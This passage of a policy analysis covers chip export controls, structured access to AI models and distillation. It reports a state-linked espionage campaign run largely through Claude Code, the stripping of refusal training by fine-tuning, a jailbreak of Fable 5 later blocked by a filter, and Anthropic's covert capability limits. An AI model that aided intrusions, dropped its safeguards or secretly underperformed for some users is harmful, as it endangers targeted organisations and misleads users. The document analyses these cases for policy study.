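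Users probably build their own replacements less often than these cases suggest. Writers remember PARAM and BeiDou because they succeeded. Nearly every country relies on foreign navigation satellites, and only a handful have built their own system. China and India also had large pools of engineers and governments willing to pay for years of inferior results. A smaller rival with the same grievance might have kept using what it was offered.

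## Does refusing to sell slow a rival or push it to build its own?

India started its PARAM supercomputer programme and China approved its BeiDou satellite navigation system while both could still use the foreign technology these systems would replace. Refusing to sell at all can slow a rival at first and still leave it with a stronger industry later. The rival immediately goes without the product, but over several years its manufacturers benefit from customers who would otherwise have bought the better foreign version. American controls on AI chips are the main current test. They have kept China short of computing power without stopping its progress in AI, and since January 2026 the Chinese government has turned away many of the chips that Washington was willing to sell.

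### A model of when to refuse

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) analyses the seller's choice mathematically. In the model, a technologically advanced country (the leader) decides whether to share a dual-use technology with a less advanced one (the laggard), and then both decide how heavily to arm. The technology is equally useful for weapons and consumer goods, so sharing it makes the laggard both richer and more dangerous.

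Each country has one unit of labour. Its technology level, α₁ for the leader and α₂ for the laggard, is the amount it can produce with that labour, and the gap between the two levels is the technological distance. Each country divides its output between guns (G) and consumer goods, or "butter" (X). With probability σ there is peace, and each country consumes its own butter. Otherwise there is a conflict, and the two countries divide all the butter in proportion to their guns. σ therefore measures how secure a country's output is. The leader's expected payoff is:

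U₁ = (1 − σ) · G₁/(G₁ + G₂) · (X₁ + X₂) + σ · X₁

The last variable is absorptive capacity, λ. A transfer raises the laggard's technology to λα₁, so a laggard with λ = 1 matches the leader and one with λ = 0.5 reaches half the leader's level.

If peace is certain, nobody arms and the leader loses nothing by sharing. Otherwise, each country wants (1 − σ)(α₁ + α₂)/4 guns. A laggard that cannot afford that many spends everything it has on guns, which happens when:

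α₂ < (1 − σ)/(3 + σ) · α₁

Below this threshold, a small improvement in the laggard's technology hurts the leader, because the laggard turns all the extra output into guns. Above it, the two countries have equal numbers of guns, and the leader benefits from a more productive laggard because there is more butter to divide.

Suppose the leader's level is 100 and conflict is certain, so the threshold is about 33. A laggard at 20 is below it and makes 20 guns and no butter. The leader makes 29 guns and 71 units of butter and keeps 59 per cent of the butter, for a payoff of 42. If the laggard improves to 25, the leader's payoff falls to 38. But if a transfer lifts the laggard to 100, each country makes 50 guns and 50 units of butter, and the leader keeps half the butter, for a payoff of 50. The leader would therefore refuse a transfer that raised the laggard only to 25 but would agree to share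 all its technology.

| Laggard's starting level | Leader's payoff if it refuses | Payoff if the transfer lifts the laggard to 100 | Payoff if it lifts the laggard only to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 42 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 30 | 35 | 50 | 37.5 |

The leader blocks a complete transfer to any laggard that starts below 12.5. If the laggard can absorb only half of the technology, this threshold rises to about 26. The leader blocks fewer transfers when peace is more likely. If peace and conflict are equally likely, it blocks a complete transfer only to laggards that start below about 5.

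Camacho and colleagues describe a "low-technology trap" in which the leader refuses to sell to the countries furthest behind and those least able to absorb new technology, so they stay behind. When conflict is certain, a laggard that can absorb a third or less of the leader's technology never receives an offer.

### What the patent data show

To test the model, Camacho and colleagues counted the patents that inventors from one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018. They treated sanctions between two countries as a sign of possible conflict, and they counted countries in the top half of the world patent ranking as leaders. Their equation is of a type that economists use to explain trade between pairs of countries. For a leader's patents in a laggard when there are sanctions between them, the important part is:

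patents = exp(… − 0.096 × log(distance) + 0.232 × log(capacity))

Distance is the difference between the two countries' patent counts, and capacity is the laggard's own count. With the other held constant, doubling the distance is associated with about 6 per cent fewer patents, and doubling the laggard's capacity is associated with about 17 per cent more. Both results are in the direction the model predicts. Sanctions by themselves made almost no difference.

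This is fairly weak support. Companies, not governments, decide where to patent, and they have little reason to patent in a country with few customers and few firms able to copy their inventions. Camacho and colleagues report that their results survived a check for such effects in countries without sanctions, but they do not give the figures. When they compared only the top and bottom quarters of countries, where the trap should be easiest to see, the effect of capacity was no longer statistically significant. Patents also convey little know-how, as American chemists found when they tried to work from confiscated German ones.

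A larger problem with using the model to guide policy is that it assumes a laggard never improves if the leader refuses to sell to it. In terms of time saved, this makes T(alone), the time the laggard would need without the leader's help, infinite. The model therefore cannot show whether refusal pushes a rival to build its own technology. It also has only one supplier, and it covers only one period, so neither country considers later effects.

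In an extension of the model, a leader always shares its technology if the laggard can absorb all of it and has more than three times the leader's labour. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so the model, applied literally, implies that the United States would share its technology if China could absorb all of it. The leader shares because its rival becomes so rich that the leader does best by making only guns and taking a share of the rival's butter. No American government reasons like that, so the model is more useful for showing that a partial transfer can be worse for the leader than either a refusal or a complete transfer.

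### From a ban to licences

Developers train and run AI models on specialised processors, and the best come from American companies, chiefly Nvidia. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it changed the performance limits and began requiring a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

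President Trump partly reversed this policy. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, he said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a powerful chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. The new terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would deny such applications. They now considered each one on its merits if the seller met several conditions:

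- exports to China and Macau could not exceed half of the American sales of the same product
- the seller had to certify that the exports would not delay any American customer's order
- an independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment
- the buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely

American officials still refused Chinese-owned companies outside China by default. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could therefore hope to get an H200 chip for a data centre in Beijing but not for one in Malaysia, even though American officials could presumably inspect the Malaysian one more easily.

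In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released normally confidential government licensing records. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and officials approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that some of the approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. The records, dated 11 May, mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips China received.

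Nvidia later sold licensed Hopper products to China, worth $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### Why Beijing turned chips away

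The Chinese government had been restricting the same imports. Early in 2026 it approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and press reports suggested that more than 400,000 chips might reach China's leading AI companies. By July officials were reportedly planning to admit fewer than 200,000. They wanted companies to train models on these chips and use Chinese processors for inference, which means running trained models. By November several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. These later figures come from unnamed sources in a Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

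The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If all 600,000 chips had come from the $2.4 billion of licensed sales, each would have cost $4,000, even though Chinese companies were ordering a much weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, at a list price of nearly $12,000. At the prices H200 servers sold for in China in late 2025, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips. Unless the sources overestimated the size of the stockpile, the rest must have come from sales in other quarters or through other channels.

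Beijing's behaviour contradicts the model, in which a laggard always accepts better technology because it has no future industry to protect. Chinese officials were apparently willing to have less computing power now so that Chinese chipmakers would get more customers and practice. But they let in some H200s for training, where domestic chips were weakest, and kept most of the remaining market for domestic suppliers.

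### Would more sales keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of selling. In April he said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The argument for selling depends mainly on software. Most Chinese AI companies write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which works only with Nvidia's chips. About a dozen Chinese chipmakers offer alternatives that are incompatible with one another. Each Nvidia sale delays the improvement of Huawei's software, because a company that switches to Huawei has to rewrite its programs, and in doing so it finds faults in the software and helps to improve it.

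Some historical evidence suggests that access to foreign technology makes a rival less driven to build its own. Imported British and Russian engines made it less urgent for China to finish its own, and free access to GPS made its BeiDou satellite navigation system less urgent too. Chinese technology companies still want American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of the weaker RTX Pro 5500s, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

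But a buyer can become dependent only if its government allows it, and Beijing does not. Its goal of self-sufficiency also predates the controls. In a 2026 report arguing for tighter controls, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party traces that goal to the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 and the national AI strategy of 2017. The committee also quotes Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". Selling more H200s in 2026 would therefore probably not have persuaded China to stop developing its own chips. At most, it would have taken some customers from Huawei for a few years, and Beijing was already limiting how many.

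Sales also bring in revenue, some of which pays for research. The US government collects a 25 per cent tariff on the chips because they are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China. On $2.4 billion of sales, the tariff would be about $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their selling price. But the revenue argument is weak when factories are already full. The Select Committee reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was short of capacity for packaging advanced chips, and that all three big suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need, expected demand to exceed supply in 2026. If Nvidia turned down Chinese orders, it could then use most of that capacity to make chips for other customers.

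### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Supporters of refusal argue that China has plenty of talented AI engineers but too few chips. Their main evidence is an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Huawei's leading processor, the Ascend 910C, is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor.

At that rate, Huawei would need more than four years to make as many chips as Washington had approved by May 2026. If its output doubled every year from 2025, and it started in January 2026, it would finish around August 2027. On these assumptions, delivering all the approved chips at the start of 2026 would have saved China between 19 months and a little over four years of production. The lower figure is more realistic, since other Chinese companies also make AI chips. The deliveries would have given China computing power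 sooner, but its engineers would learn little about how to manufacture chips from owning finished ones.

The 200,000 figure may be too low, because American officials who defend the controls have a reason to stress how little China can make. It may also be too high, because some of Huawei's output relied on parts made outside China. In October 2024 researchers found that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B, although Huawei had been under a strict American ban since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had ordered nearly three million of these parts as if for its own products and then passed them to Huawei. Any that Huawei used in 2025 would make Chinese factories look more productive than they were.

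Memory may be as serious a constraint as processors. According to the Select Committee, China's main memory maker, CXMT, was not yet mass-producing high-bandwidth memory, so Chinese chip designers depended on imports.

High prices are also a sign of a real shortage. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. A server with the newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars from China, cost more than 20 million. Beijing's import restrictions must have caused part of the H200's price increase, so American policy was not the only cause.

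The shortage has not stopped Chinese developers. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot have innovated under pressure by concentrating on models that need less computing power. The Select Committee says Chinese companies also trained on restricted Nvidia chips and copied abilities from American models by distillation. If so, China's progress shows that refusing to sell good chips has a limited effect when developers can economise and find ways around the restrictions, but not that they can easily manage without those chips.

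### The machines that make the chips

The effect of a refusal lasts longer when it covers the equipment needed to make a product. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the features of a circuit onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to keep them out of China, and seven years later China still could not make 5-nanometre chips at scale, according to the Select Committee. Without EUV machines from abroad, T(alone) for making such chips at scale has therefore been at least seven years from 2019. It is less clear how much of that time the machines would have saved, since Chinese factories would also have needed the know-how to use them.

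The controls on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines were much looser. They covered only some Chinese chipmakers, and the others bought as many machines as they could. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024, and in 2024 China spent $38 billion on products and services from the leading foreign equipment makers. The partial ban thus gave Chinese companies a reason to stockpile while still allowing some of them to buy.

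These machines help Chinese factories make better chips than the controls were meant to allow. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that factories had upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and help from outside engineers, well enough to sustain production of 7-nanometre chips for phones and AI. The Select Committee cites this report, though it is hard to reconcile with the committee's own statement that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has yet to produce advanced processors in volume. The upgrades also give Chinese engineers experience with the inner workings of the machines, and similar experience taught their counterparts a good deal about Russian centrifuges.

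Chinese equipment makers such as Naura and AMEC are supplying more advanced production lines, although they still trail foreign companies in most types of machine. One would expect refusal to sell to have pushed China hardest in equipment, because a chipmaker has little reason to risk its output on an untested domestic machine until losing a foreign supplier such as ASML forces it to.

### Does refusal make companies innovate?

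Chinese steel plants all lost access to foreign technology after 1960, but those with Soviet-trained staff were far more likely to modernise anyway. This is some evidence that losing access led plants to innovate only if their engineers already had the necessary skills.

By that standard, Chinese chipmaking is more like the trained plants than the untrained ones. Its designers have used Western software and foreign factories for years, and its manufacturers own tens of billions of dollars' worth of foreign machines. If refused technology, China is therefore more likely to build its own industry, though slowly and expensively, than to get stuck in the low-technology trap as a less industrialised country would.

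The steel comparison cannot show that the refusal caused the innovation, because no Chinese plant kept its access to foreign technology. The trained plants might well have advanced faster with that access, since they bought Western equipment that complemented their own as soon as they could.

The effect of refusing to sell is also hard to isolate for chips. American controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but so did Beijing's restrictions on the H200, and Chinese subsidies and plans for the industry came before both. The controls probably sped up the switch to Chinese suppliers by making every foreign supplier look unreliable. Even a generous licensing policy could not easily undo that, because a company that saw Washington ban the H200 and then allow it, and then saw shipments stop, has good reason to keep a Chinese alternative ready.

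### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Some of the chips that Washington refuses to sell reach China anyway. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips through a California company, ALX Solutions, in at least 21 shipments via Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore had arrested nine people in a separate case that February. The total amount smuggled can't be reliably estimated from such cases, because they include only the smugglers who were caught. High prices in China suggest that smuggling falls well short of demand.

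Chinese companies that could not legally import Nvidia's best chips have found it easier to rent them, using them over the internet from data centres in other countries. ByteDance reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 Blackwell B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. That is more than three times the number of H200s that any large internet company has reportedly received in China, and the B200 is a better chip. Alibaba also reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres.

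American export rules distinguished between owning chips and renting them. As Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains, American officials confirmed in May 2026 that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in any country. A Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to a Chinese customer, as long as its own purchase was legal. Rented chips stay outside China, and the owner can cut off a customer at any time, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

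The Commerce Department moved to restrict this practice on 16 November 2026, the day before Nvidia announced its halt. Overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials saw an unusually high risk of diversion. It took effect immediately, but companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to obtain the new licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

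If the rule works, it could reduce Chinese developers' computing power more than the end of H200 shipments, because the rented chips were newer and Beijing was not blocking their use. It may also send more orders to Huawei, since a developer that can neither import nor rent American chips has few other suppliers. The effect depends largely on whether data centres can identify their real customers. The rule requires them to investigate direct and indirect ownership, but this can be difficult. TSMC made nearly three million parts for Sophgo before outside researchers found one inside a Huawei processor.

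## How does using an AI model through an interface differ from holding a copy?

A company that rents chips can keep any model it trains on them, but one that sends requests to somebody else's model keeps only the answers. Interface access resembles black-box supply in this respect, but the answers can be worth much more than a navigation signal or a weather forecast. A rival can gain a good deal without holding a copy, because a frontier model can write software, break into computer networks and do some of the research that goes into the next model. The supplier can cut the rival off, but when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, everybody else lost access too.

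### Structured access

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gave this controlled way of supplying AI its name. Developers were then debating which models, code and papers to publish. Shevlane thought the debate overlooked that a model is a tool as well as information. People can copy and share the file that holds its weights, and they can also run it on a suitable computer to write essays or sort messages. A developer can let customers use the tool without giving them the file, much as a laboratory that prints DNA to order screens each order and keeps the printer.

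Publishing only part of the information works badly. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. The release was useless without that code, but people who found a substitute online got the whole chatbot. A developer also cannot take back information it has shared or stop the recipients from passing it on.

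Structured access combines limits on use with limits on copying. The supplier decides who may use the model and for what, monitors requests and blocks customers who break the rules. It also has to stop customers from altering the model or building an unrestricted version, which would make the rules easy to escape.

Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that approved customers could use through an API. At the time, OpenAI did not want customers to build open-ended chatbots with it, but in November 2022 OpenAI launched its own, ChatGPT. A supplier that keeps control of a model can loosen the rules as easily as tighten them, and may have commercial reasons to loosen them.

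### Three ways to supply a model

A leased private copy falls between interface access and open weights. The supplier installs the model on the customer's computers but locks it. This suits a bank or ministry that wants to keep its data on site. Shevlane describes several possible locks, such as a licence key that expires, or encrypted weights that work properly only with a secret key held in special hardware.

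| | Interface access | Leased private copy | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the user receive? | Outputs | A locked copy | The weights |
| Can the user alter the model? | Only in ways the supplier offers | Not unless it breaks the locks | Yes |
| Does the supplier see the use? | Yes, if it keeps records | Usually not | No |
| Do the safeguards hold? | Mostly, and the supplier can repair them | As long as the locks do | No, the user can remove them |
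| Can the supplier withdraw access? | Yes, within hours | When the key expires, if the locks hold | No |
| What remains afterwards? | Outputs and anything made with them | The same, plus the model if the user has broken the locks | Everything |

A leased copy of an AI model is a riskier form of black-box supply than a Russian centrifuge. Soviet engineers who took apart the Nene jet engine still had to guess its tolerances and work out how to make its alloy, but someone who gets past the protections on a model immediately has a perfect copy and can duplicate it for almost nothing.

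Even an unlocked copy is a finished product, though. Its owner can run and adapt it but does not learn how the developer chose the training data or fixed problems during training.

The owner also needs servers to run the model, while a customer using it through an interface needs only a laptop. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about ten chips. H200 servers usually hold eight chips, so the owner would need two servers, which together would cost more than 12 million yuan in mainland China at October 2026 prices.

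### Do the safeguards hold?

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out the filters and undo the refusal training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that undoing it takes a few dozen training examples and a few minutes.

Interface access does not always prevent this. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. Gomes also describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers used this service to remove the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. The supplier can at least inspect the altered model or stop offering the service.

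A developer that offers its model through an interface can also repair a safeguard for all its customers at once. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Within about two and a half weeks, Anthropic had a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). As a result, programmers had more harmless requests refused. A developer that finds a similar flaw in an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

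### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

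Woodward and Rogoyski apply the 80 to 90 per cent figure only to the tactical work. The group's members had already chosen the targets and built the system that directed the model. If they then did the remaining 10 to 20 per cent of the tactical work, the same staff could run five to ten operations in the time that one used to take. That is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its results.

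The group could presumably break into networks already, so Claude let it do so faster and more often but did not give it a new ability. Its members learned little about how to build a model like Claude, and they did not need to.

Anthropic is the original source for all these figures, and it had an interest in showing that its model was powerful and its staff vigilant. But outsiders know about the campaign only because the group used an interface that Anthropic could monitor. If the hackers had used a downloaded model, they might have left traces on their victims' computers, but no supplier would have had a record of their requests.

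Monitoring did not stop the campaign in time to protect every target. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign and banned accounts as it found them, but the bans could not recover the data the group had already taken. The group should not have had access to Claude, because Anthropic does not offer it in China.

Suppliers have since caught users doing other kinds of work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that these included state surveillance and weapons software, and that some had links to China, Russia, Iran or Yemen. Such lists show what people try to do with a model, but not how often they succeed or how many operations the supplier misses.

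The potential gain from use has also grown. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test, published in July 2026, in which AI models tried to get through a simulated company network. This would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. But the testers had switched off the suppliers' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have had more trouble.

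### What could a rival laboratory gain as a customer?

AI companies now use their own models to do research, and a competitor that buys access could do the same. Its gain would depend largely on how much of the work the model could finish without help.

Suppose a rival laboratory bought access to a model that could finish half of its research tasks. Its researchers would still have to do the other half, so they could finish at most twice as many tasks as before. If they also had to check the model's attempt at every task, and each check took a tenth of the time the task would take by hand, they could finish about 1.7 times as many (1/(0.5 + 0.1)). The real gain would probably be smaller, because the tasks the model could not do would tend to be longer and because a laboratory short of chips has to wait for its experiments however quickly it writes the code.

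Heavy use could also be expensive. If each of the laboratory's 200 researchers used, say, $2,000 worth of AI a day, the bill for 250 working days would be $100 million. A large technology company could afford that, but a university could not.

A customer would probably gain less than the developer, which can use its newest models before selling them and knows best how to apply them to its own research. As an invented example, suppose AI help doubled the developer's speed, so that it made a year's progress in six months. If the customer got half of the extra speed, it would make a year's progress in eight months, saving four. Saving several months on every year's work would make interface access more valuable to a rival than many of the technology licences that governments have argued over. The customer would still fall further behind the developer.

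A supplier can also sell some customers a worse service. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the limits in June 2026 after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal in a similar way, but it did so openly, and users knew roughly how large the errors were. A laboratory that suspects a hidden limit can't tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because the supplier had limited the model.

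Suppliers have reason to watch such customers closely, since some want to use the model's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses the Chinese developer MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

### Open weights in Chinese military research

An army has good reasons to avoid using an AI model through a foreign company's interface. The company could keep the army's questions about a planned operation, and it could stop answering them halfway through. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An open-weight model on the army's own computers avoids both problems.

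Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the army's main research institute, the Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama 2 to gather and process intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but because the researchers had their own copy, Meta could neither see what they were doing nor switch the model off. The researchers trained their version, ChatBIT, on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and the reporting did not establish whether the army ever put it into service.

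Llama 2 probably saved the researchers very little time. Meta released it in July 2023, and about two months later Alibaba published Qwen-14B, a Chinese model of similar size that they could have used instead. But Alibaba's engineers had followed the design of Meta's first Llama model, so Meta's openness may have helped Chinese developers more than the two-month gap suggests.

By 2025 Chinese arms makers were using Chinese models. That February the state-owned company Norinco presented a self-driving military vehicle that, according to Reuters, ran on DeepSeek's AI. If a Chinese developer gives away a good enough model, an American company's refusal to publish its own makes much less difference to the Chinese army.

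Downloaded weights become outdated. The version of Llama that the ChatBIT team used was more than a year old when Reuters described their work, and much better models had appeared by then. An interface customer usually gets a new model as soon as the supplier releases it, while someone with a copy has to wait for better weights to be published.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The US order against Anthropic is the clearest test so far of whether a state can withdraw access to a frontier model. It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems.

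| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls, after 18 days |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence without setting a public rule for everyone. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also let officials require a licence when a product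 might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Neither power fitted the order well. The department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given officials power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought officials lacked it. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

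Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the model's weights never left the United States. Export law developed around goods and documents sent abroad, and it has no settled way to deal with a customer who uses a model without receiving a copy.

### How well did the cutoff work?

No earlier export control could have taken a product away from its users as quickly as this one did. Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 p.m. and suspended both models that evening. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

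But everyone lost access, including Americans, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the European Union lost access too, only days after Anthropic had offered it Mythos following weeks of negotiation. To cut off only a rival, a supplier has to know which customers work for that rival, and the hackers of 2025 had already shown how hard that is.

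A rival would have lost very little during the 18 days without Fable 5. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed on sale. When Anthropic tested a range of them, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. A Chinese laboratory that had been using Fable 5 could have switched to a slightly worse model, and it would have kept all the code that Fable 5 had already written for it.

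The order probably influenced Anthropic more than it influenced any foreign government. Before the controls ended, the company agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity. OpenAI was under pressure too. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners on 26 June and waited until 9 July to release it broadly, according to Hogue-Spears's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

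### Was the order justified?

There was a reasonable case for acting quickly. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept its users from accessing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If those safeguards had failed completely, every extra day of access could have done more damage. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the order, accept in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that such a failure could give a hostile user real advantages against banks and infrastructure. An anonymous White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours ..." (quoted by the Atlantic Council).

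The evidence of an emergency looks weak. Officials never publicly identified a specific threat, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the model's safeguards. The company wanted to resume sales, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that the model had shown no unique danger.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. The Atlantic Council's more detailed proposal would require officials to send Congress written evidence of broad, continuing harm within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The time limit would not have affected the June controls, which lasted only 18 days, but the requirement for written evidence might have.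 Officials would have had to explain why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the weaker models that could do the same things.

### The turn to Chinese open-weight models

Critics of the order also argue that it sent customers to China. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2, which it promoted as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been, but training a large language model takes longer than a day or two, so the models must have been largely finished already.

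Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models' share rose from less than 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that rise must have come before the order, which was less than three weeks old when they wrote. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, and the figures leave out people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The order gave customers another reason to consider Chinese models, but many had already chosen them for their price and quality.

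The lesson about dependence may matter more to governments than the sales. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that American allies now know they can lose it without notice. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and keep open-weight models in reserve. They do not think most countries can afford to train their own frontier models.

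Washington also can no longer see what people do with AI once they stop using American interfaces. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push use to places where nobody monitors it. This argument is stronger for serving ordinary foreign companies than for serving a rival's intelligence services, which will move to their own computers anyway once they have a good enough model.

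Relying on Chinese open weights also carries some risk. Hogue-Spears reports that in July 2026 China's commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Beijing cannot recall weights already downloaded, but it can stop developers from publishing the next version. A foreign ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers would still have a working model, but it would be out of date after a few years.

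## Can a rival turn access to a model into a model of its own?

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models on several tests. American officials accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. A rival with interface access can use a model's answers to improve its own model, a technique called distillation. The answers cost little, but the rival needs a strong model and a lot of computing power to start with. Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers a few months on each model.

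### How distillation works

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher.

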